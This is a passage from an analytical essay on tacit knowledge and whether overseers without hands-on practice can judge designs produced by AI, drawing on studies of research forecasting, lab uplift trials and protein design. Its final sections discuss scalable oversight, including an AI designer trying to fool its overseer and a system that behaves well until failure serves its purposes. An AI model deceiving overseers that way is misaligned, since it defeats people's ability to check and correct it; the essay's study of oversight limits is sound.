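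Collins thought Dreyfus had overrated the body, because people can gain interactional expertise without doing the work. He thought belonging to a community mattered most. Collins extended this argument to language models in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024). He called their progress startling but argued that learning from the internet differs from growing up among people, which gives humans their basic moral understanding. He thought this helped explain why ChatGPT stated fabrications as fluently as facts. He also allowed that later systems, able to understand speech and recognise objects, might acquire an equivalent upbringing, which makes the dispute an empirical one.

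### A narrower definition

In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge, which requires neither a body nor a community. Under this definition, a system tacitly knows a rule if the rule is written nowhere in it but an internal structure matching the rule causes its behaviour. Conforming to the rule is not enough. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, so its correct answers do not show which rule it uses.

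Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge, which Budding explains with an imaginary network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network's inputs and outputs must mean something. It must process all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower through one shared mechanism, rather than memorising each sentence. Those sentences must also share a property inside the network that sends them to that mechanism. Researchers can test whether a mechanism is shared by altering it. If it is, the answer changes for every sentence about the tower, whereas altering a memorised answer changes only one.

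Davies believed neural networks failed the last condition, because a word such as "coffee" produces a different internal pattern in each context. Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar, and that language models produce similar patterns for words with similar meanings. Her main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited an early language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to most paraphrases and did not affect most unrelated facts. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Other researchers later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the model may not have stored the fact where Meng's team edited it.

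Budding's argument is sound, but it shows only that a model can hold knowledge in a form nobody can read directly. It doesn't show that a model can have the know-how that builders cannot write down, because its example is the location of the Eiffel Tower, which people know explicitly. Her distinction between having a rule and conforming to it still matters to anyone who relies on a model's verdicts. One image classifier recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training set. A model that rates designs could likewise rely on some accidental feature of the good ones.

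### Learning from what experts do and choose

Experts may be unable to explain their skill, but a model can study records of them using it. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, 320 short exchanges in which a child made a mistake, each with a novice's reply and an expert's. They asked the model to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

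Then 456 people who had never tutored mathematics replied to new mistakes, using one of four guides or no guide. Each reply received marks out of ten for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average mark fell below the experts'.

| Guidance the novices received | Gap behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| The model's steps, written without seeing any exchanges | 0.48 |
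| The model's steps from the exchanges, limited to three | 0.46 |
| The experts' own steps, from interviews | 0.43 |
| The model's steps from the exchanges, with no limit | −0.09 |

With the best guide, novices scored about as well as experts, although the margin of error runs from −0.78 to 0.61. GPT-4o also did the marking. Cho and colleagues compared its marks with those of experienced tutors and repeated the work with other models. They did not measure whether children learned more.

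About four-fifths of the model's advantage over the experts' guide came from the marks for caring. Its steps began with acknowledging the child's effort and ended with encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement as one option among many. Any tutor could have given this advice, so the model seems to have found relational tacit knowledge. The exchanges also contained everything the tutors had done, whereas a written record of a laser builder's work would probably have left out the length of the lead.

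Experts also show what they know when they choose between pieces of work. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much of these choices anyone can put into words. They collected 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts in seven fields and set 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which papers would win prizes. They built three predictors for each task. The first used only checks that a program can run. The second added criteria stated in words, which a language model applied. The third learned directly from the texts and people's judgments of them.

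They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a text that people had chosen above one they had not, so guessing scores 0.5. On readers' votes for short stories, the programs and stated criteria together scored 0.665, and the predictor that learned directly scored 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that words could capture was therefore:

(0.665 − 0.5)/(0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57 percent

The share was generally lowest in creative writing and peer review. It was higher in mathematics and coding, though it fell to 74 percent on one mathematics task and 72 percent on one coding task. It was about 85 percent for readers' votes on jokes. For academic papers, it was 64 percent for prizes, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. When the two better predictors disagreed about which paper would be cited more, the one that had learned directly was right 4.4 times as often.

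The unexplained part tended to be larger where more people took part in each judgment, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. Spangher and colleagues tested other explanations, such as missing criteria and weak models, and found that these did not account for it, but they do not claim to have shown that it is tacit knowledge. Their results show that a model can learn patterns in expert choices that no checklist contains. But these are patterns in what people favour. Reviewers' unstated reasons may include fashion as well as good judgment, and a widely cited experiment may still be wrong.

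Much of the knowledge used in physical work is never written down. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 scientists who work in laboratories or in the field, and points out that unwritten knowledge cannot be in the text a model learns from. Video would not convey how a fusion fuel capsule feels through a precision tool. A robotics student at a remote site got little help from ChatGPT because she could not describe how her robot was moving. A fusion scientist said that there was often no clear right or wrong about data quality, and that he had to decide whether a disturbance was bad enough to repeat the measurement.

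These are opinions from a small, mostly early-career group, and the interviewers did not test any AI system. Some obstacles had nothing to do with knowledge. For example, one laboratory banned phones and laptops because they could contaminate its work. A biochemist in the group imagined an assistant that would record her mistakes and warn the next person to use the same protocol.

### Helping novices at the bench

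A model without craft skill might still help people acquire it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance.

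In the group with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without them. More of the group with models completed cell culture, one of those tasks (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), but the difference could be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Written tests had suggested a much larger benefit. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 beat 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Forecasters expected 27 percent of the participants with models to finish the core laboratory tasks, and 12 percent of those without.

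So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Earlier laboratory trials were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants that found no evidence of a benefit from AI, and another with ten whose results suggested one.

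Some novices who used models failed because of choices they made before the practical work began, so a lack of tacit skill does not explain every failure. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, for which they examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in November 2026. One task began with choices that participants could make entirely on a screen. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used choices that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the practical part to as much as 41 percent.

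The models had often given wrong advice on this step, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 29 may have been more capable than the others, so 41 percent is probably too high for the whole group. But even a skilful novice will fail at the bench if the instructions are wrong.

The cell culture results also count against the idea that people can only learn tacit skills from a mentor. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard, because trainees traditionally learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells that way. More than half of the people without AI models managed it alone. Videos may have helped, since they can show some of what Collins called ostensive knowledge. The trial did not test whether participants could judge if someone else's design would work.

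### Learning from results

A system that acts and observes the outcome can learn things that nobody has written down. This already works in games and mathematics, where checking is quick and exact. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems. A neural network proposes moves or proof steps, the rules of the game or a proof checker determine the result, and training on that result improves the network.

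The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had argued against Polanyi that solving a problem needs only a way to generate candidates and a test to recognise a solution, with rules of thumb to guide the search. Chuma and colleagues think these systems prove him right about the test but wrong about the rules of thumb, because a sense of which paths are promising guides their search, and nobody can put that sense into words. The networks acquired this sense much as weapons designers acquired theirs, by seeing how their choices turned out, but over vastly more cases.

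In a laboratory, each result takes longer and is harder to interpret. A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, combined robots, recipes from published papers, and software that interpreted each result and chose what to try next. In 2023, its team reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists disputed how the software had identified the products, and in January 2026 the team corrected its claims about which materials were new and what the laboratory had made. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore treats A-Lab as evidence that the parts can work together, but does not treat its results as a reliable count of new materials.

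A system that misreads its results also learns the wrong lessons. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts succeed, and the software recognises all 10 but also mistakes one failure in five for a success. It will record 28 successes, 18 of them false, and plan its next experiments from that record. Running more experiments will not help if it keeps making the same mistake.

Reading raw results is a skill, and published papers are a poor place to learn it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine tasks, partly because the images scientists select for papers may lack the ambiguity of everyday data. Running an instrument also takes more than knowing the subject. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a 2025 study of AI agents operating an atomic-force microscope, in which agents that answered questions about the field well were not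 reliably competent in the laboratory.

Choosing the next experiment is harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of real biology laboratories. The agents were given everything known at the time and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although with a one-sentence hint they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The Glasgow group working with sapphire had a similar problem when they did not realise that the length of the thread mattered. However, the criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so an agent with a better idea would have lost marks.

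Except in a few kinds of chemistry, people still do most experiments. The Stanford scientist James Zou says automation becomes much harder when animals are involved (quoted in Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). *LabVLA* (2026) presents a model that can control laboratory robots through several fixed procedures in simulation. Real laboratories also have equipment that drifts, chemicals that vary, contamination and unexpected failures.

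Hall reports a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, in which 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages such as physical experiments, and 41 percent had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may have included too many heavy users of AI.

### What a model can bring to judging designs

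As untested ideas pile up, people or models must decide on paper which ones deserve a test. A model trained only on text lacks whatever the text leaves out. From the laser literature of 1970, it could have learned the equations for the electrodes, but not that a banister rail would work as one. Omissions matter less when established theory can fill them. The model might have worked out from ordinary physics that a long lead would slow the pulse, but it could not have worked out from any theory that Fogbank needed an impurity.

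A system that runs many builds could learn craft knowledge from the results, and might eventually judge designs better than its overseers. They would then struggle to check its reasons, because the system might be unable to state them. Chuma and colleagues call a result "rootless" if people can verify it but nobody has the understanding that usually comes from producing it. One example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, found with the AI model Fable in 2026. Mathematicians could confirm the counterexample with a short calculation, but overseers have no such shortcut for most physical designs.

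The overseers may also lose experience as the system gains it. Chuma and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors, after a few months of routine AI assistance, found fewer growths during colonoscopies without it. Like the W80's designers, the system would have experience only of the conditions it had tried.

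## How well people and models judge research before it is run

Nobody seems to have measured how much more accurate experienced weapons designers' predictions were than those of their computer codes. Such a comparison is practical in AI research, where an experiment may need only a computer and a few weeks of someone's time. Researchers have started to collect judgments of untested AI research ideas and compare them with the results when people carried the ideas out.

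These studies are also clearer evidence about judgment than the laser story, because people can copy the code for an AI experiment exactly. If the experiment fails, the cause is less likely to be a manual skill that nobody passed on.

### Ideas that looked better on paper

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) started with ideas that experts had already reviewed. In an earlier study, researchers and a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each proposed new ways of instructing language models, for example to reduce bias or improve accuracy. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from gave the AI's ideas higher scores.

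Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each received a random idea from topics they knew. Nineteen got a person's idea and 24 got one of the AI's. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote it up as a short paper. A new group of 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, scored the results.

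| Average score out of 10 | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than people's on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of people's ideas on every measure. The reversal is less certain, because with only 43 ideas the final differences could be due to chance. The differences are significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but four or five reviews of one project are not independent tests of the idea.

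An idea's score before the experiment was also a poor predictor of its score afterwards. The AI ideas that most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the second group less.

Random scoring errors could explain why the two sets of scores were only weakly related, but not why the AI's ideas lost so many points as a group, because such errors raise about as many scores as they lower. The second group of reviewers may have been stricter, since people's ideas also lost 0.63 points overall, but the AI's ideas lost three times as much. The first reviewers probably overrated something that the AI's ideas had in common.

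### What the experiments revealed

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments by subject. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One admitted that this was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, almost all of them discussed the results. For example, one of the AI's methods for making a model more empathetic did little better than simply telling the model to show empathy. Reviewers could have suspected this beforehand, but finding out required running the comparison.

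Other faults may have been visible in the proposals. The second group complained of missing comparisons with established methods, unsuitable measures of success and high computing costs, problems the first group had hardly mentioned. The reviewers of the Ewing's sarcoma replication likewise objected to the substitute cell lines only after seeing the results. A checklist might catch some of these faults, so they are weak evidence that reviewers need tacit knowledge.

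The AI's ideas were also less realistic about the work involved. The people and the AI were both asked for projects that would take at most three months, but six of the AI's ideas called for human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Reviewers had praised one of these ideas for planning to use native speakers, then criticised the finished project for leaving them out. Si and colleagues found the same pattern when they excluded all six ideas, so unrealistic plans explain only a small part of the fall.

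The study covers one narrow type of research and a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about the ideas current models produce. It is better evidence about the reviewers, who were experienced researchers in the field but could not tell which ideas would do well.

### Predicting which of two methods wins

Reviewers in that study had seen the results, but their final scores were still opinions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used measured performance instead. They took pairs of methods compared in a published paper, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and asked which had worked better. The winner was the method that did better on more standard tests (benchmarks). They used only pairs with at least three benchmarks and no tie.

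A language model wrote the descriptions, with instructions to leave out the results, and students checked the test pairs against the papers. This produced 1,585 pairs for testing and 6,000 older ones for training. Each test pair included at least one method published after the training cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model, so the answer could not have been in its training data.

Wen and colleagues asked 25 researchers to judge 45 of the test pairs. Five researchers with a relevant background judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent, about the same as guessing. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, still raised accuracy to only 60 percent.

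GPT-4.1 also scored about 52 percent on the full test without special training, even when it could consult earlier papers. After training on the outcomes of the 6,000 older pairs, it scored 77 percent. The trained system got 29 of the experts' 45 pairs right, or 64.4 percent.

The trained system's lead over the experts was only seven pairs. With only 45 pairs tested, the experts' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 percent. These pairs also seem to have been harder than average, since the system did worse on them than on the full test. But reviewers who are right half the time on such pairs add nothing, according to the earlier calculation of what a review is worth.

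Wen and colleagues tested whether the trained system relied on shortcuts. Published papers usually report that a new method beats older ones, so a model could do well by choosing whichever method looks newer. The system was about as accurate when the older method had won. It also did well when the names of famous laboratories were added to the losing descriptions. It slightly favoured longer and more complicated ideas, and Wen and colleagues could not rule out other shortcuts.

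They also tested the system on 33 unpublished comparisons between a new idea and an existing method, taken from the project in which Si and colleagues had people carry out ideas. The system got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) repeats the approach using public leaderboards, which rank methods by their results. Smaller models trained on past outcomes matched or beat leading general-purpose models. The work covers only language research and does not test whether the forecasts would help a laboratory choose better projects.

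Forecasts in the natural sciences are harder to compare. Wen and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues in which language models outperformed experts at predicting neuroscience results. The models had to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered findings. Wen and colleagues consider this an easier task, because a small trained model can get more than 80 percent right. A reader may be able to spot a finding that does not fit the rest of an abstract without being able to predict the real result from a research plan.

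### Agreeing with experts

Much of AI safety research has no quick measure of success. For example, nobody can use a leaderboard to check a proposal for detecting deception in future models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tests whether models agree with experienced safety researchers about which of two proposals is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed about 53 percent of the time. Among revised judgments in which they were strongly confident, they agreed 68 percent of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others came from misreading the proposal.

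The final test contains 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and human agreement on these is an estimated 77 percent. This figure overstates how much researchers agree about ordinary proposals, because Baig and colleagues excluded close calls and uncertain judgments. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Almost all the models scored too close to 50 percent to distinguish from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

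A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the model had enough time. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the model did little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might change both the researchers' preferences and the models' scores.

The larger problem is that nobody carried out the proposals, so a model could score badly either because it has poor judgment or because it disagrees with experts who are wrong. On the same kind of test built from the first reviews in the study by Si and colleagues, a model would have lost marks for correctly predicting that the AI's ideas would disappoint. TASTE measures how well a model can stand in for a panel of experts, which is useful only as far as the panel's judgment is good.

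### Choosing experiments as the results come in

Researchers rarely have to judge a whole project in advance. They usually try something, look at the result and decide what to do next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks. They kept most details of those tasks secret, but published an example that was not one of the eight. In it, the researcher has to choose the best training text from a large pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages.

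The person or model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

The multiplier measures a model's skill by comparing how much computing time an expert and the model need to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

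TASTE and TasteVal test different things, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the low scores on TASTE. In TASTE, a model gives one verdict on a proposal that nobody will run, whereas in TasteVal it sees a poor score after a poor choice and can try something else. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores and the scoring method on four of the tasks, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that some of the models' apparent judgment depends on quick, clear feedback.

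The tasks also rewarded familiar methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a wholly new component. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the test provides little evidence about judging a radically new design.

Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well whether it wrote and ran its own code or only gave instructions to another agent. The uncertainty is wide, but for this kind of work a judge may be able to learn enough from reports of results. This fits Collins and Evans's view that someone can understand a field without doing its practical work. However, the model still chose every experiment and saw how it turned out.

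### Proteins that had to work in a laboratory

Proteins are a physical case where testing is cheap enough to try hundreds of designs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory tests of small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five target proteins. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences and selected candidates for testing. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their target, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). At least one design worked for each target.

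All 322 designs had passed a selection on paper, and about nine in ten still failed to bind. The selection may still have helped, because the success rate of the designs it rejected is unknown and could have been far lower. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a success rate of 19 percent, but that came from separate experiments.

The model did much better in a second round of tests, on changes to existing antibodies. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 (70 percent) of the 182 new sequences bound. In another test, 179 (66 percent) of 272 fragments based on five therapeutic antibodies still bound. These results fit the pattern from the weapons laboratories, where predictions seemed more reliable for small changes to a working design than for a new one.

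A low success rate may be acceptable when tests are cheap. If each design has a 10.9 percent chance of binding, independently of the others, a laboratory needs to test only 26 to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.891²⁶ ≈ 0.95). A 10.9 percent chance of success would not be enough to approve a new type of reactor. Binding is also just an early requirement for a drug, which has to be safe and effective in patients.

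The studies compared judgments with quite different standards of truth:

| Study | Object of judgment | Judges | Standard of truth | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 43 ideas for AI experiments | Expert reviewers | Other experts' scores after the experiments | The AI's ideas went from ahead to behind |
| Wen and colleagues | 45 pairs of AI methods | Experts and a trained model | Performance on benchmarks | Experts 48.9% right, model 64.4% |
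| Baig and colleagues | 92 pairs of safety proposals | Language models | Experts' preferences | Best model agreed 60% of the time |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | The next experiment, in eight AI tasks | Experts and language models | Scores on hidden test data | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts |
| OpenAI | 322 new protein designs | GPT-6.2 and specialised models | Binding in a laboratory | 10.9% bound |

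### Missing knowledge or noise

Experts may predict badly because they lack knowledge that would help or because the result depends partly on chance. More experience helps only with the lack of knowledge.

The experts in the study by Wen and colleagues showed little sign of a shared intuition, right or wrong. On average, each agreed with the majority of their group of five 75.1 percent of the time. Because each person's own vote counts towards the majority, five people tossing coins would agree with their majority about 69 percent of the time. The experts therefore agreed only a little more than they would have by guessing, which suggests that the pairs were too hard for them to judge in nine minutes.

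But the outcomes were not all chance, since the system got 77.0 percent of the full test right after training on outcomes alone. When it was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, it got 48.0 percent. A weapons designer who knows which calculations to trust but can't write a textbook about it has similar knowledge. Wen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the gap, which is that the model had produced the written reasoning itself when it could barely beat chance, so the reasoning was probably poor.

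Some of the useful knowledge was also already written down, but it was scattered through papers that a busy reviewer might not read. On a sample of 600 pairs, giving untrained GPT-4.1 the abstracts of related papers lowered its accuracy from 42.0 to 38.8 percent, but giving it summaries of the full papers raised it to 53.0 percent. (Scores could fall below 50 percent because the model saw each pair in both orders, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong.)

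Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much chance limits the prediction of experimental results. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs, given the results of earlier experiments in the same run, and divided each error by the typical change between one experiment and the next. Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. The researchers also repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated from the variation that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models closed about half the gap between these two figures, which puts their error at roughly 0.41.

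Much of the remaining error is therefore noise that experience could not remove. Better judgment could remove at most 0.20. The true limit may be lower, because the noise estimate leaves out any variation in how the agent that wrote the code interpreted the same instructions. Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask the human experts to make these predictions, so nobody knows whether they would have been more accurate.

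The experts handled noise better than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. The Glasgow group learned a similar patience from its Russian visitor. People seem to form this habit by being misled by their own results, but it can be written down in a sentence, and a developer could put it in a model's instructions.

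None of these studies tested the tacit-knowledge explanation directly. A direct test would have to compare people who have run many experiments with people who have read as much but run few. Wen and colleagues had suitable participants, since 68 percent of their experts had published on the topic they judged and the rest had read widely about it. But they did not report each group's accuracy.

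## When an AI makes the design and the overseer has never built one

Nobody has directly compared how well builders and well-read outsiders predict which designs will work. The worry about overseers who have never built anything therefore rests on an argument:

1. Whether the design works depends on something its description leaves out.
2. Only practice with similar designs teaches people to notice such things.
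3. The overseer has not had that practice.
4. Nobody can test the design cheaply before committing to it.
5. The overseer's approval is therefore weak evidence that the design will work.

### How well the argument holds

The descriptions left out both the laser's short lead and the impurity in Fogbank. But a computer-checked proof contains everything its correctness depends on. A protein's sequence also describes the molecule completely, yet about nine in ten of the new proteins OpenAI tested did not bind. An overseer can have a complete description of a design and still be unable to work out whether it will function.

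The claim that only practice helps is too strong. Someone could have worked out from ordinary physics that a long lead slows the pulse, and Collins found a gap in the case for LIGO without having built a detector. Practice also fails more often than that claim implies. The designers of the W80 warhead had long experience and still missed its weakness in the cold. An experienced reviewer's approval is weak evidence when even builders don't know what matters.

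An overseer without hands-on experience can sometimes hire people who have it, although for a new kind of design there may be nobody to hire. The lack of a cheap test matters most. A laboratory that can test hundreds of proteins does not need to understand why one binds, but an overseer who cannot test a design has to judge it by review alone.

How reliable the approval is then depends on how many of the bad designs have flaws that are visible in a description. Suppose that 50 of 100 designs would work, and that a reviewer passes all of those. The reviewer also rejects 90 percent of the designs with visible flaws, but none of the other bad ones. If 40 of the 50 bad designs have visible flaws, 64 designs pass and 78 percent of them work. If only 10 have visible flaws, 91 pass and 55 percent of them work, which is hardly better than the 50 percent from approving everything.

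A capable AI system may correct the visible flaws before it submits anything. In the case with 40 visible flaws, 90 of the 100 designs would then work, and the reviewer would pass all 100. The designs would be much better, but the review would add nothing.

The table applies the argument to an overseer without practice.

| Design | Can failure depend on something the description omits? | Is there a cheap test before commitment? | Does the argument apply? |
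|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that a computer can check | No | Yes | No |
| A small protein meant to bind to a target | Yes, such as laboratory conditions | Yes | No |
| A microchip layout | Yes | Partly, because simulation is cheap but manufacture is not | Partly |
| A warhead with remade materials | Yes | Only for the parts that do not need a nuclear explosion | Yes, for the nuclear package |
| The first full-sized reactor of a new type | Yes | Only for components and small versions | Largely |

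*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that some research on making AI safe is much easier to evaluate than the rest, and that difficulty in evaluating it may be a barrier to handing it to AI. A proposed safeguard would be hard to evaluate, for example, if its failure would show only after a powerful system was in use.

### Is checking easier than designing?

People who hope to supervise AI by checking its work assume a wide generator–verifier gap, meaning that work is much easier to check than to produce. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but which anyone can quickly check. That check involves trying out the finished site, and it would be much harder to judge from the code alone whether the site would work.

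John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputed the assumption that checking a solution is easier than producing one in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He argued that the assumption comes from thinking about problems whose solutions are easy to check, which computer scientists call NP. For other problems, producing a solution can be easier than checking it. Writing a program that eventually stops is easy, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it will stop. A commenter added that multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone given only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

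Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that such cases matter little in practice because an overseer can send back anything too hard to check. If an overseer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one barely over six inches, they can ask for a taller one. Wentworth answered that this does not help against a designer trying to fool the overseer, because the flaw could be anywhere. He thought reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake.

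Christiano conceded that security flaws in software are hard to find. But he argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, and that a critic whom nobody believes can prove it exists by attacking the system. This is a good argument about software, where an attack is an easy way to test the real system. A critic of an unbuilt reactor can't prove a flaw this way. Another commenter noted that confirming a flaw is also much easier than confirming that no flaws remain, which an overseer needs to know before approving a design.

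Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He believes most things in his house have faults that he would have paid to avoid if he had known what to look for. Since buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI. A commenter replied that people still gain enormously by relying on others instead of making everything themselves.

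Checking a design can be easier than producing it and still be unreliable. Judging a refrigerator is far easier than building one, for example, but most buyers still do it badly. An overseer needs checking to be reliable enough for the decision at hand, however hard the design was to produce. Buying a poor refrigerator is a tolerable mistake, but some designs leave much less room for error.

Christiano's advice to send back whatever is too hard to check is useful, but an overseer who follows it will reject some excellent designs because nobody can explain them.

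### When neither the AI nor the overseer has practice

An AI system that has only read about a technology can still check a design's calculations and look for contradictions. But if the overseer learned from the same documents, both may miss the same problems, so their agreement adds little evidence that the design will work.

The closest precedent is Livermore, where the first two tests failed even though the physicists could read Los Alamos's documents. More skilled readers might have done better, but nobody knew enough about those designs to be sure. An overseer who has never built such a design should treat the AI's confidence as a reason to build a test version, not as a substitute for one.

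### When the AI has practice and the overseer does not

A system that has learned from many builds may be unable to explain its choices, so its overseer may have to approve designs that people cannot read.

Radio-frequency chips, which handle wireless signals, already include such designs. Engineers normally shape the metal structures on these chips by adjusting a few familiar templates. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton described a method that considers almost any shape. The group trained a neural network on simulations to predict how a pattern of metal would respond to high-frequency signals, then searched for patterns with the response they wanted. The resulting designs looked random, and Sengupta said people could not really understand them, but that the designs could outperform conventional ones.

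The researchers could still check the designs without understanding them. They simulated the electromagnetic fields with conventional software, which solves well-established equations and does not rely on the neural network's predictions. They also had circuits manufactured and measured their performance. The measurements mattered because the network had learned from simulations, and any mistake in those simulations would have carried over into its predictions.

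This case is favourable for an overseer because the physics is well understood, a test chip is small, and a failed one harms nobody. Even so, the researchers measured only the properties they chose, soon after manufacture, so their measurements would not reveal a structure that deteriorates over ten years.

When the overseer cannot check a design directly, they can rely on the system's record, but a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. After 30 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be almost 10 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The record also applies only to similar designs, and it offers little protection against a system that behaves well until a failure would serve its purposes.

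### When the overseer is losing the practice

Overseers who once did the design work may lose their skill after AI takes over, and their successors may never acquire it. The nuclear weapons laboratories faced a similar problem when test explosions stopped, although with AI the work continues and people do less of it.

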